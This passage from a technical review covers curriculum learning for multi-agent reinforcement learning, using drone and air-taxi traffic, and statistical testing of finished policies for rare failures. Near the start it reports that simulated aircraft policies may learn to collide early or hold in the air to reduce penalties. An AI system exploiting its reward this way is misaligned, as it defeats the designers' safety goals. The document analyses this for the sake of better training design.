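Direct training is a weak baseline if it never starts to learn. Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, give an example from urban air mobility, the planned use of electric aircraft as air taxis and for deliveries in cities. They simulated 30 flights on three routes with a merge and a crossing. Each aircraft could slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and all learned one shared policy. A scheduler could delay departures to limit how many aircraft passed each bottleneck in any 200 seconds.

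With a limit of six aircraft, training settled after about 30,000 episodes. With eight, the policy was still changing at up to 120,000 episodes. With no limit, near mid-air collisions remained the main penalty, and training failed. Chen and colleagues warn that in dense traffic a policy may learn to hold every aircraft in the air, or even to collide early to avoid further penalties.

Both habits make sense given the reward. An aircraft loses 1 for a near mid-air collision, and smaller amounts for flying too close to others, for changing speed and for every step in the air. Suppose an aircraft has 80 steps left in dense traffic, where the smaller penalties add up to 0.02 per step. It would lose 1.6 by flying on, so it loses less if an early collision ends the flight. In light traffic, with penalties of 0.005 per step, it would lose only 0.4 by flying on. Holding can also reduce an aircraft's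 losses. An aircraft that exceeds its maximum flying time loses 1 and leaves the simulation, so it can lose less by waiting until time runs out than by joining the merge, if joining would bring two near mid-air collisions.

A policy that could already separate the traffic would avoid most of these penalties, but training cannot get an untrained policy to that point by changing one aircraft's behaviour at a time. A curriculum could help by starting with light traffic, where continuing to fly is worthwhile from the beginning. The study does not test this. It instead keeps the traffic limit in operation as well as in training, which makes the target distribution itself easier. The policy trained with a limit of ten aircraft met the study's safety target with up to seven aircraft per 200 seconds, but not with eight.

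Direct training can also fail for reasons that have simpler fixes than a curriculum. When two merging aircraft react to each other, either could speed up while the other slows down, and both may pick the same action. Chen and colleagues improved training considerably by having each aircraft react only to those ahead of it, so that the one behind always gives way. Changing the reward so that a collision never saves an aircraft from later penalties might help too. A curriculum may therefore beat direct training only because the direct run was badly designed.

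Another useful comparison is with training at a single intermediate difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that policies trained in dense traffic generally do well in lighter traffic, but the reverse may not hold. If training with eight aircraft throughout works as well as moving from six to ten, the designer can skip the stages.

### Equal-budget tests with one agent

The clearest equal-budget tests with a safety limit come from two benchmarks in which one agent learns alone. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built one of them, *HASARD*, on the video game Doom. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up poison. In Collateral Damage, it stands still, fires rockets at moving targets, and incurs a cost for harming nearby neutral characters. They trained one constrained method for 100 million steps on each of three difficulty levels and compared it with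 300 million steps on the hardest level alone. The table also includes their separate result for 500 million steps of direct training with the same method. All results are for the hardest level.

| Task | Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Curriculum, 300 million steps | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| | Direct, 300 million | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| | Direct, 500 million | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| Collateral Damage | Curriculum, 300 million steps | 15.32 | 5.22 |
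| | Direct, 300 million | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| | Direct, 500 million | 14.51 | 4.97 |

With equal experience, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by about a third in Collateral Damage. It did not clearly make the agent safer, since cost rose by 26 percent in Remedy Rush and hardly changed in Collateral Damage. The cost limit is about 5 in both tasks, judging by where the constrained methods settle, so the curriculum mostly helped the agent earn more reward at a similar level of harm.

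Part of the curriculum's gain is faster learning. With 200 million extra steps, direct training closed more than half of the gap in Remedy Rush and about four-fifths of it in Collateral Damage. These two tasks were also likely to favour a curriculum, because Tomilin and colleagues chose them for their large drop in performance between levels.

The results in CRAX are more mixed. Tomilin and colleagues again divided an equal budget over three levels, this time with several constrained methods and four tasks. They found no gain in Point Goal, where a robot drives to goals past hazards. In Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the curriculum improved performance for every method except the one with a damped multiplier, which had gained so much in Doom. The curriculum also improved performance in Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, and in Humanoid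 Height, where a humanoid has to walk while crouching.

The results of direct training help explain this pattern. Five of the six constrained methods stayed below or close to the cost limit of 25 on the hardest level of each of the four tasks. The table shows the range of their results.

| Task | Reward, direct training | Cost, direct training | Effect of the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 7–64 | 18.8–26.6 | No gain |
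| Reacher Reach | 19–140 | 20.8–25.0 | Gain for all methods but one |
| Walker Pathway | 628–2,098 | 6.3–14.8 | Gain |
| Humanoid Height | 376–2,753 | 5.3–7.7 | Gain |

In the two walking tasks, direct training produced policies more cautious than the limit required, so a curriculum could raise the reward without breaking the limit. In Point Goal, most methods had already reached the limit.

Reacher Reach does not fit this explanation, because its policies were close to the limit and still gained. Poor tuning may explain part of the gain. On the easiest level of that task, the tighter limit on updates raised the standard Lagrangian method's reward from 38 to 109 without a curriculum. If direct training on the hardest level was equally far from its best settings, tuning might have produced some of the same gain.

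### How many training runs are enough

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much results on CRAX depend on the seed. The 95 percent confidence interval was about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and they used ten seeds for their main experiments.

By this standard, a 10 or 20 percent advantage across three seeds is weak evidence, and many multi-agent curriculum studies use only three. The gain in Remedy Rush would be clear even with three seeds, but the gain in Collateral Damage might not. Running more test episodes doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same few policies more precisely. The spread between runs also depends on the task, and it may be larger for several drones learning at once than for one robot. Designers should therefore measure it for their own task before choosing the number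 of runs.

### Easy games that teach the wrong lesson

A curriculum can also do worse than no curriculum. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The players were four language models whose weights stayed fixed throughout the experiment. After each game, another model wrote a short lesson based on the record of play, and the players read it before the next game.

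The final game lasted ten rounds. Players could contribute to a shared pot, then pay to punish each other. The full curriculum led up to it with a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a short game with a shared pot. Each condition had about 30 trials.

| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff | Compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | |
| Short shared-pot game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
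| Full set of games, random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full set of games, simple to complex | 153.6 | −27.4% |

The loss from the full curriculum is almost seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small loss after a single practice game could easily be chance. The random order did better than the planned one by about 2.7 standard errors. Comparing the curriculum with no preparation would have been enough to show that it did harm, but only the comparison with the random order shows that the planned order made the harm worse.

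The early games were so short that selfish play was the rational choice, and the players carried this conclusion into a longer game where cooperation could earn more. Madmoun and Lahlou found this "learned pessimism" in 62 percent of the reasoning they classified. When they replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as considering the options carefully, the average payoff rose to 251.1. They conclude that the lessons caused the harm rather than the structure of the curriculum. But the players carried experience from one game to the next through the lessons, so replacing them removed most of what the curriculum taught. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test a curriculum that starts with games where cooperation is rewarded, and they acknowledge that it might have worked.

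Reading advice is very different from reinforcement learning, so we can't infer anything about drones from the size of the loss. The mechanism could still apply. For example, the student car described earlier may have learned from helpful traffic to expect other drivers to make room.

### When gains recur

Curricula help most often when agents trained without one almost never earn a reward, as in Zhao and colleagues' landmark task. The early scenarios also have to make success more likely, whether that takes fewer agents or more.

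Gains are also common when training time is short. With more training, they shrank in both Doom tasks, and the driving curriculum's lead over domain randomisation shrank too. This agrees with *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, where a curriculum speeds up learning but barely changes the final result, and helps mainly when most of what the network observes is irrelevant to the task. In reinforcement learning, however, more training time may not be enough for direct training to catch up, because a policy that has learned to hold every aircraft stops collecting the experience that would correct it.

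The two CRAX walking tasks suggest that an overly cautious policy also leaves room for improvement. In all these cases, the early stages of the curriculum must reward behaviour that still works in the final task.

The gains on these benchmarks were mainly in reward. Once a constrained learner's cost is below the limit, reducing it further does not improve the training objective, so the learner will tend to use any new skill to increase reward. A designer who wants the curriculum to produce fewer collisions therefore also has to lower the limit, and use the same lower limit for direct training in the comparison.

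## How a curriculum can hide failures

A policy trained with a curriculum can have a higher average success rate than one trained directly and still be more dangerous in some scenarios. It may have lost skills from earlier stages, kept behaviors that only worked while the airspace was nearly empty, or learned from an unrealistic mix of traffic.

### Forgetting earlier scenarios

A neural network uses largely the same weights for every scenario. When training moves from two drones to four, each update adjusts the weights to suit four and can erase behaviour needed only with two. Teacher algorithms that rarely select nearly solved scenarios add to this risk, because the policy then gets little further training on them.

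Forgetting only becomes visible when someone retests the earlier scenarios. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020), an early study with one learner, trained a network on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The curriculum started with random two-box subsets of a 16-box puzzle and added one box at a time. The researchers saved a copy of the network when it first solved 95 percent of puzzles of a given size, and tested each copy on 500 puzzles of every size. Copies from later stages solved more of the large puzzles but fewer of the small ones. Each round of training used only new puzzles of the current size, so the network never returned to the smaller ones.

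Another early study, *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), had mixed results in a game where a defender tries to stop an attacker's pieces from reaching the top level of a board. Training the defender on boards with few levels before taller ones improved its play when the starting position left room for mistakes, but the two periods of training interfered badly with each other when the position left very little room. Raghu and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but a bad habit learned in the early games could also harm play in the later, harder ones.

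A teacher can even cause cycles of forgetting. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, trained one agent to collect any of 107 items on request in the game Minecraft. One version of their teacher selected items more often when the agent's success rate on them was rising. When the agent got better at finding saplings, the teacher selected them more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items. The teacher then selected those more often, and the agent forgot how to obtain items underground. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number it could collect fell sharply. That number recovered after about 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, once the agent's success rate on underground items began to rise again.

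A second version of the teacher scored each item by

|p_fast − p_slow|,

where p_fast and p_slow are running averages of the success rate over a short and a long period. This score is high when success is rising or falling, so the teacher returned to items that the agent was starting to forget, and the cycles did not occur. The agent learned 82 items, compared with 79 for the first version at its best. A single test at the right moment would therefore have missed the forgetting almost entirely. Each result comes from one training run, and an item counted as learned at a success rate of just 5 percent. For safety, this score has a weakness. A fall from 99 to 95 percent means five times as many failures, but it changes the score by at most 0.04.

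More recently, *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) found forgetting in teams. Two agents learned to cook and deliver soup in a series of simulated kitchens, with 100 million training steps in each. A score of 1 means as many deliveries as one perfect agent could make alone. After plain training on one easy kitchen after another, the average score over all of them was 0.05. A team would get the same average over 20 kitchens by scoring 1 in one and delivering nothing in the other 19. However, the kitchens in each series were equally difficult, so this was not an easy-to-hard curriculum.

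Tomilin and colleagues tested such a curriculum separately, with five easy kitchens, then five medium and five hard ones. Its teams scored 0.65 in the hard kitchens, while teams trained only in hard kitchens scored 0.33. But the comparison covers each level only during its own part of the training and includes no later test in the easy kitchens, so these scores would be the same even if the teams had forgotten everything they learned there.

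A measure called backward transfer makes the loss explicit. If R(k, i) is the success rate in scenario type i after stage k, and there are T stages with one new type in each, then

BWT = [Σ (R(T, i) − R(i, i))] / (T − 1), summed over i = 1 to T − 1.

Negative backward transfer means that later training made the policy worse at earlier types. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for a single simulated car that learned four kinds of parking in turn. With PPO, which learns only from new experience, backward transfer was −0.904, meaning that the car's success rate at the first three kinds had fallen by an average of about 90 percentage points by the end of training. A policy that passed an advancement test by luck can also seem to forget later, so R(i, i) should come from a fresh test.

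Replay, meaning continued practice with earlier material, is the most direct remedy. Nolle and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, here the last million steps. Each stage lasted 500,000 steps, so the first stage's experience began to leave the store at step 1 million and was gone by step 1.5 million. Success at the first kind of parking started to fall at about step 1.25 million, when half of that experience was left. Replacing the curriculum with domain randomisation, in which the kind of parking is chosen at random for every episode, avoided the problem, and the car did about as well as when it learned each kind separately.

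When several agents are learning, stored experience also becomes outdated because the other agents' behavior has since changed. Running new episodes in old scenarios, as Su and Aouf do for 40 percent of training, avoids this problem. After all the stages, their two drones still succeeded in 95, 100 and 90 percent of episodes in the first three mazes. This is consistent with little forgetting, but they trained no version without replay for comparison. A fixed share of replay also leaves less training for each earlier maze as the curriculum grows. If replay is divided evenly, a single earlier maze gets the full 40 percent of training, but six earlier mazes get less than 7 percent each.

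Another approach protects the weights that earlier behaviour depends on. Elastic weight consolidation adds the penalty

(c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the quantity that training minimises. Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier stage, Fᵢ estimates how important it is to the earlier behaviour, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019), in *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, agents forgot two Atari games after 50,000 episodes of a third, and the penalty prevented much of the loss, with one run per agent. In the parking study it helped only a little, improving backward transfer from −0.904 to −0.764 at best. In the easy kitchens, a version with a running estimate of Fᵢ raised the average score from 0.05 to 1.61.

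The program gave the kitchen teams a label identifying their current kitchen, and their network had a separate output layer for each kitchen. In tests of three methods for reducing forgetting, removing these separate layers cut scores to about a third of their original level. A drone in flight would lack this advantage because it has no label identifying which training scenario the current traffic resembles.

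Protection against forgetting that works for two agents may also fail for four. In the medium kitchens, with the same penalty, the forgetting score (0 for no loss, 1 for total loss) was 0.06 with two agents, 0.82 with four and 0.69 with five. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that such learning gets harder with every added agent, but one agent alone forgot more than two did, and four agents forgot far less in the easy kitchens (0.19) than in the medium ones.

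Networks that accept any number of neighbours can also forget earlier tasks. In *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues, 2026), agents move into a series of formations, and these networks forget earlier formations because the rules they learned for one may not suit the next. The paper's remedy is to freeze the part of the network that encodes how the agents are connected. *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises changes to the parts that represent relations between agents and turn those relations into actions, and reports that this prevents forgetting in StarCraft and a foraging game.

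Strong evidence shows that later training can erase earlier skills, in teams as well as single agents. The evidence is weaker for safety because these studies measure success, deliveries or game scores. A team could remember how to reach its goals but forget how to avoid collisions, or the reverse.

### Learning from the wrong mix of traffic

A curriculum changes how often each situation appears in training. This does little harm if the policy's observations identify the situation. If they don't, the best action depends on how common each possible situation is, and a curriculum can train the policy on the wrong frequencies.

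Suppose a drone reaches a crossing at the same time as another aircraft and cannot tell whether the other will yield. Going first earns 10 if the other aircraft yields and loses 90 if it does not, because the two then come too close. Waiting earns 4 either way. If the other aircraft yields with probability q, going first is worth

10q − 90(1 − q) = 100q − 90,

which is more than 4 only when q is above 0.94.

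| Traffic | Share that yields | Value of going first | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90% | 0 | 4 | Wait |
| In the curriculum | 98% | 8 | 4 | Go first |

The policy learns to go first. It has a near miss in 2 percent of these encounters during training, but in 10 percent in real traffic. Too many dangerous encounters in training can cause the opposite error, the excessive caution described earlier. To detect either error, the designer can test the same policy in the curriculum's traffic mix and the real mix, and compare its failures and delays.

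*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the curriculum includes every situation that occurs in the target distribution, changing the frequencies can alter the best policy only where the agent's observations leave some relevant fact uncertain. If the other aircraft broadcast whether it intended to yield, the drone could learn the right response to each message, however common each one was in training.

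The simplest correction is to keep the hidden fact at its true frequency and let the curriculum change everything else. In the example, 90 percent of aircraft would yield at every stage, while the number of drones and the size of the airspace changed. The disadvantage is that the policy gets little practice with rare dangers. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose those dangers more often, but corrects what the policy learns from them:

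1. The teacher picks a scenario, for example one in which the other aircraft will not yield.
2. At each step, the method calculates the probability of each possible hidden fact from its true frequency and the agent's observations so far.
3. It draws a hidden fact from these probabilities and simulates the agent's chosen action under it.
4. The policy trains on the reward and next state from this simulation instead of those from the teacher's scenario.

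Before the drone has observed anything useful, the simulated aircraft yields 90 percent of the time, whatever the teacher chose. Going first is then worth 0 on average, so the drone learns to wait. Suppose 80 percent of yielding aircraft slow down early, and only 10 percent of the others do. Once the drone has seen the aircraft slow down, the probability that it will yield is

0.90 × 0.80 / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 99 percent,

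and the drone learns to go first in that case.

Jiang and colleagues ran two experiments, each with a single agent and ten runs per method. In the first, the agent crossed up to eight rooms and then chose an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70 percent of the time and gave a reward of 3, while the banana was correct 30 percent of the time and gave a reward of 10, so the banana had the higher average reward (3.0 against 2.1). A regret-based teacher kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its agent did worse than one trained with domain randomisation. When the apple's chance of being correct was fixed at 70 percent, the same kind of teacher produced an agent that solved mazes with more rooms and learned to choose the banana.

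In the second, a car drove around race tracks with patches of invisible ice. In the target distribution, ice covered about 6 percent of the track on average. The table shows average returns on new tracks.

| Training | Target ice | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 581 | 95 | −76 |
| Regret-based teacher | 543 | 43 | −115 |
| Same teacher, true ice frequency | 618 | 75 | −79 |
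| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 | −1 |

Restoring the true ice frequency raised the regret-based teacher's result on the target distribution by 75 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. SAMPLR kept that gain and did much better on heavy ice. The uncorrected teacher had trained its car on less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more room for regret. The paper's introductory example instead describes a driver who becomes too cautious after training on too much ice.

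These experiments show that distorted frequencies can harm a single agent, although they measure return rather than crashes. The example of the yielding aircraft is an extrapolation from them. SAMPLR also needs the true frequencies and a simulator that can restart from any state. While several drones are learning, the share that yields keeps changing, so there is no fixed frequency to restore. Even after training, unfamiliar partners may yield more or less often than the drones in the simulator.

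### Habits that outlast the easy stages

A drone that trains alone can fly straight at full speed without any risk, and by the end of that stage it may hardly ever do anything else. Suppose giving way takes three "slow down" actions in a row. An untrained policy that picks randomly among three actions will do this once in 27 attempts on average. If solo training has reduced the probability of slowing down to 2 percent per step, the policy will do it only once in 125,000 attempts. When other drones appear, collisions will gradually weaken the habit of flying at full speed, so the drone can still learn to give way, but training may end before it does.

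Excessive caution can persist in the same way. With two drones and a generous time limit, one can hover until the other has passed and still finish in time. In dense traffic, another drone is always approaching, and one that hovers in the middle blocks the rest. Its collision rate may still be low, so this habit is easier to find by counting timeouts and blocked routes.

A habit differs from forgetting because the policy never acquires the later skill. To check for a habit, the designer can train a new network only on the later scenarios, for as many steps as the curriculum spent on them. If the new network does better there, the early stages probably did harm. Including some traffic from the first stage onward, or making the policy explore more whenever the stage changes, might fix this. If neither helps, the designer can return to a copy saved before the habit formed.

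This mechanism has less evidence than the other two. When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order of the parking tasks, the car began with parallel parking, which it never learned well, and then did worse at the other three than when it learned each separately. They suggest that the first task left a lasting bias. But parallel parking was the hardest task, so the result is weak evidence about habits learned from easy ones.

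Networks can also become worse at learning in general. In the soup experiments, teams went through the same ten kitchens ten times. They performed about 20 percent worse while relearning the kitchens than they had the first time, and the share of inactive units in the network rose from 41 to 51 percent. A drone that adapts slowly to traffic might have this problem rather than a particular bad habit. The language models in the earlier social dilemmas carried early lessons forward, but only through written advice. It is plausible but unproven that early habits persist in drones.

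### Averages that hide a decline

An average over scenario types can rise because the policy has learned a new type, even as it gets worse at an old one. The following table uses invented numbers. Each stage introduces one scenario type, in the order of the columns. After each stage, the designer freezes the policy and runs 1,000 new episodes of every type. An episode succeeds if all the drones arrive without an unsafe event.

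| Tested after | Two drones, crossing | Two drones, head-on | Four drones | Four drones and an aircraft that never yields | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 96% | 60% | 20% | 8% | 46% |
| Stage 2 | 97% | 95% | 41% | 19% | 63% |
| Stage 3 | 98% | 88% | 90% | 44% | 80% |
| Stage 4 | 98% | 74% | 93% | 91% | 89% |

Average success rises at every stage, but success in head-on encounters falls from 95 to 74 percent after stage 2. Reading down the columns shows this decline, while the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows only how well the policy handled each encounter type right after learning it.

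Backward transfer is also an average, and it understates the problem. The changes since each type's own stage are +2, −21 and +3 points, which average about −5. The largest fall in any column is a better warning. A fall of 21 points is far too large to be chance with 1,000 episodes per cell, but with 20 it would be less than twice its standard error.

Equal weights can also give the wrong overall result. Suppose the four types make up 30, 40, 25 and 5 percent of real flights, in the order of the columns. The weighted success rate after stage 3 is

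0.30 × 98 + 0.40 × 88 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.05 × 44 = 89.3 percent,

and after stage 4 it is 86.8 percent. The last stage raised the simple average by nine points but made the policy worse for the flights it will actually make.

The right remedy depends on the cause:

| Pattern | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Success was high after the type's own stage, then fell | Train a copy briefly on this type and see whether success returns quickly | Replay: keep the type in all later stages |
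| Success is high with the curriculum's traffic but low with real traffic | Test the same frozen policy with both mixes | Rebalancing: restore the true frequencies or correct for them |
| Success never became high, or replay does not restore it | Train a new network on this type for the same number of steps and see whether it does better | Retraining: start again from an earlier copy or from scratch, with different early stages |

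The head-on encounters fit the first pattern, so replay is the remedy to try first. In Minecraft, too, the agent quickly regained its lost skills once it practised them again. The designer then has to retest every encounter type, because extra practice in head-on encounters leaves less practice for the others.

An average collision rate can hide a much higher rate in one environment. In Su and Aouf's seven training mazes, the final collision rate averages 12 percent, but it is 40 percent in the fourth maze, as mentioned earlier. These are rates at the end of training, so they do not show whether performance in the fourth maze got worse over time.

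Averages over training runs can also hide failures if they leave out failed runs. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2025) trained a single agent to judge whether two objects have the same shape, with 12 runs per setting. They excluded from their results any run that failed because of an unlucky start or catastrophic forgetting. With the simpler of their two curricula, they reported 95.9 percent accuracy in the easiest setting. If three of 12 runs had ended up guessing, with 50 percent accuracy, and the other nine had averaged 96 percent, the average over all 12 would have been 84.5 percent.

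## Testing the finished policy for rare failures

Twenty test episodes without a collision are weak evidence that a policy is safe. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the policy gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

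| Episodes, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

If a policy completes n test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. To support a claim of at most one failure per 100,000 episodes, testers therefore need about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000. With real drones on seven-minute flights, 300,000 episodes would take about four years of non-stop flying.

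The formula uses the number of independent episodes. Four drones that cross the same airspace together count as one episode because a jam or collision affects several of them at once.

### Why training episodes do not count

The bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the episodes were drawn from. Curriculum episodes are selected to help the policy learn, so the failure rate in training can differ from the rate in real flights. Suppose a policy never fails with two drones and fails in 2 percent of episodes with four. If four drones fly in a tenth of training episodes but in half of real flights, and two fly in the rest, the policy fails in 0.2 percent of training episodes and 1 percent of real flights.

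*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) found a much larger gap with POET, a method that develops scenarios and policies together. The policy, which controlled a single two-legged walker, earned a reward of around 250 on the scenarios it had trained on, but only 25 on the full range of obstacle courses, where it failed in 85 percent of episodes.

Training results also go out of date as the policy changes. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the final policy to rerun scenarios from the training logs of three single-agent tasks. The outcome changed in about 2 percent of scenarios for a parking car, 8 percent for a humanoid that has to stay upright, and 10 percent for a car on a track. The humanoid's overall failure rate fell only from 7.0 to 6.6 percent, but more than half of its recorded failures became passes and 406 recorded passes became failures.

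### Searching for failures with a predictor

If random testing takes too long to find a failure, a tester can look for failures deliberately. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, developed an early method for doing this with single agents. One agent drove a simulated racing car and another kept a simulated humanoid standing. The humanoid policy had trained for about 300,000 episodes and typically failed once in 110,000, so learning its weak points from its own failures would have taken longer than training it. The method learns from earlier, weaker policies instead:

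1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, how far training has progressed, and whether the agent fails.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many random starting conditions (1,000 for the car, 10,000 for the humanoid) and run the final policy only in the one with the highest prediction.
4. Repeat until the policy fails.

The table shows the median over five agents.

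| | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Saving in episodes | Saving in time, including training the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 27 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 61 times |

Finding a failure does not reveal how often failures happen. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests risky scenarios more often and then corrects for having done so:

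estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here Cᵢ is 1 if episode i contains a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of scenario x in the target distribution, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose crowded merges make up 1 percent of real flights but half of a 2,000-episode test. Each failure in a merge then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure in ordinary traffic gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the policy fails 20 times in merges and once in ordinary traffic, its estimated failure rate in real flights is (20 × 0.02 + 1.98)/2,000, or 0.12 percent, compared with an unweighted rate of 1.05 percent in the test.

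The single ordinary failure supplies 83 percent of that estimate. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.02 percent. Importance sampling can therefore make a policy look much safer than it is if the predictor wrongly rates common scenarios as harmless. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside importance sampling, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. In their experiments, getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

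They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. Reliability did not rise steadily, so the last version was not necessarily the most reliable. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could not rank those 36. The version selected using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

### What followed

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used a similar predictor to alter scenarios step by step instead of only ranking random ones. Their tool, Indago, found 50 percent more failures than the 2018 sampling method. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) made variety a second aim of the search, because many near-copies of one collision reveal only one weakness.

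Xu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail predictor with a world model, a network that predicts an episode step by step, including the agent's own actions. With 50 simulator runs per task, the best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures for the parking car, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for the car on a track, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best earlier predictors. The humanoid difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues counted only failures missing from the training log, because a search that starts from recorded failures can find them again.

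A search is designed to find failures, so the share of its runs that fail does not measure how often the policy fails in ordinary use. The humanoid failed in at least 43 percent of the best search's runs, compared with 6.6 percent of ordinary runs. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), a search for traffic conflicts caused collisions in 85 percent of its episodes, while the default traffic caused none.

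Importance sampling is still a common way to estimate the failure rate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes its use for near mid-air collisions and warns that neither it nor stress testing guarantees performance, because neither covers every scenario. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, where observing 100 failures without it would take about 280,000 runs. The test distribution gives every scenario some chance of selection, so the predictor's output cannot exclude any of them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples.

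### When early policies are good guides

The 2018 method assumes that earlier policies fail in ways related to how the final policy fails. In the ideal case, the probability of failure is g(x)h(θ), where g depends only on the scenario x and h only on the policy θ. The order of scenarios by failure probability is then the same for an early policy as for the final one, and an early policy that fails 100 times as often provides failures to learn from 100 times faster.

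A curriculum satisfies this assumption best near its end, when the policy already trains on the target distribution. Policies from a two-drone stage cannot show how a third drone blocks an escape route. Policies trained while collisions were harmless will crash almost anywhere, so their failures mostly show where traffic is dense.

Forgetting can reverse the ranking of scenarios by failure rate. In the invented stage-by-scenario table in the previous section, the policy fails in 5 percent of head-on encounters and 59 percent of four-drone encounters after stage 2, but in 26 percent of head-on and 7 percent of four-drone encounters after stage 4. A predictor trained on the stage 2 policy would direct most tests to four-drone encounters, although the stage 4 policy fails more often in head-on ones.

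Early policies can still be useful when the training scenarios differ from those in the test. Uesato and colleagues trained their driver on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have appeared in the test, and none of those had caused a failure, so repeating old failures was useless. The predictor still found a failure within a few episodes. It could generalise because the same 12 numbers described every track. A predictor built for two drones could not generalise to four in this way, because it has no inputs for the third and fourth.

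A designer can reduce these problems by running copies of the policy from each stage on the target distribution and training the predictor on those results. A few hundred random episodes with the final policy would then help show which copies rank the scenarios correctly, especially if the episodes include some failures.

### Probably approximately safe scenarios

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, combine testing with further training. Their method also handles one agent:

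1. Train a policy for 100,000 episodes, along with a second network that compresses each state into a short code.
2. Run the policy 1,000 times and mark each run as safe or unsafe.
3. Fit two boundaries around the safe states in the compressed space, one strict and one generous. From the number of unsafe runs, calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation.
4. Find states between the two boundaries, where safety is uncertain, and identify the starting states that lead to them.
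5. Train for another 100,000 episodes from those starting states, then calculate the bounds again.

"Probably" refers to the 99.9 percent confidence level that Prashant and Easwaran set, and "approximately" refers to the violations that the bounds still allow. The guarantee assumes that every starting state is safe and that runs in use come from the same distribution as the 1,000 sampled runs. It no longer applies if real traffic differs from the simulator's.

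| | Ant (four-legged robot) | CartPole (balancing a pole) |
|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| After further training on uncertain states | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| After further ordinary training instead | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| After adversarial curriculum training instead | 9–24% | 10–19% |

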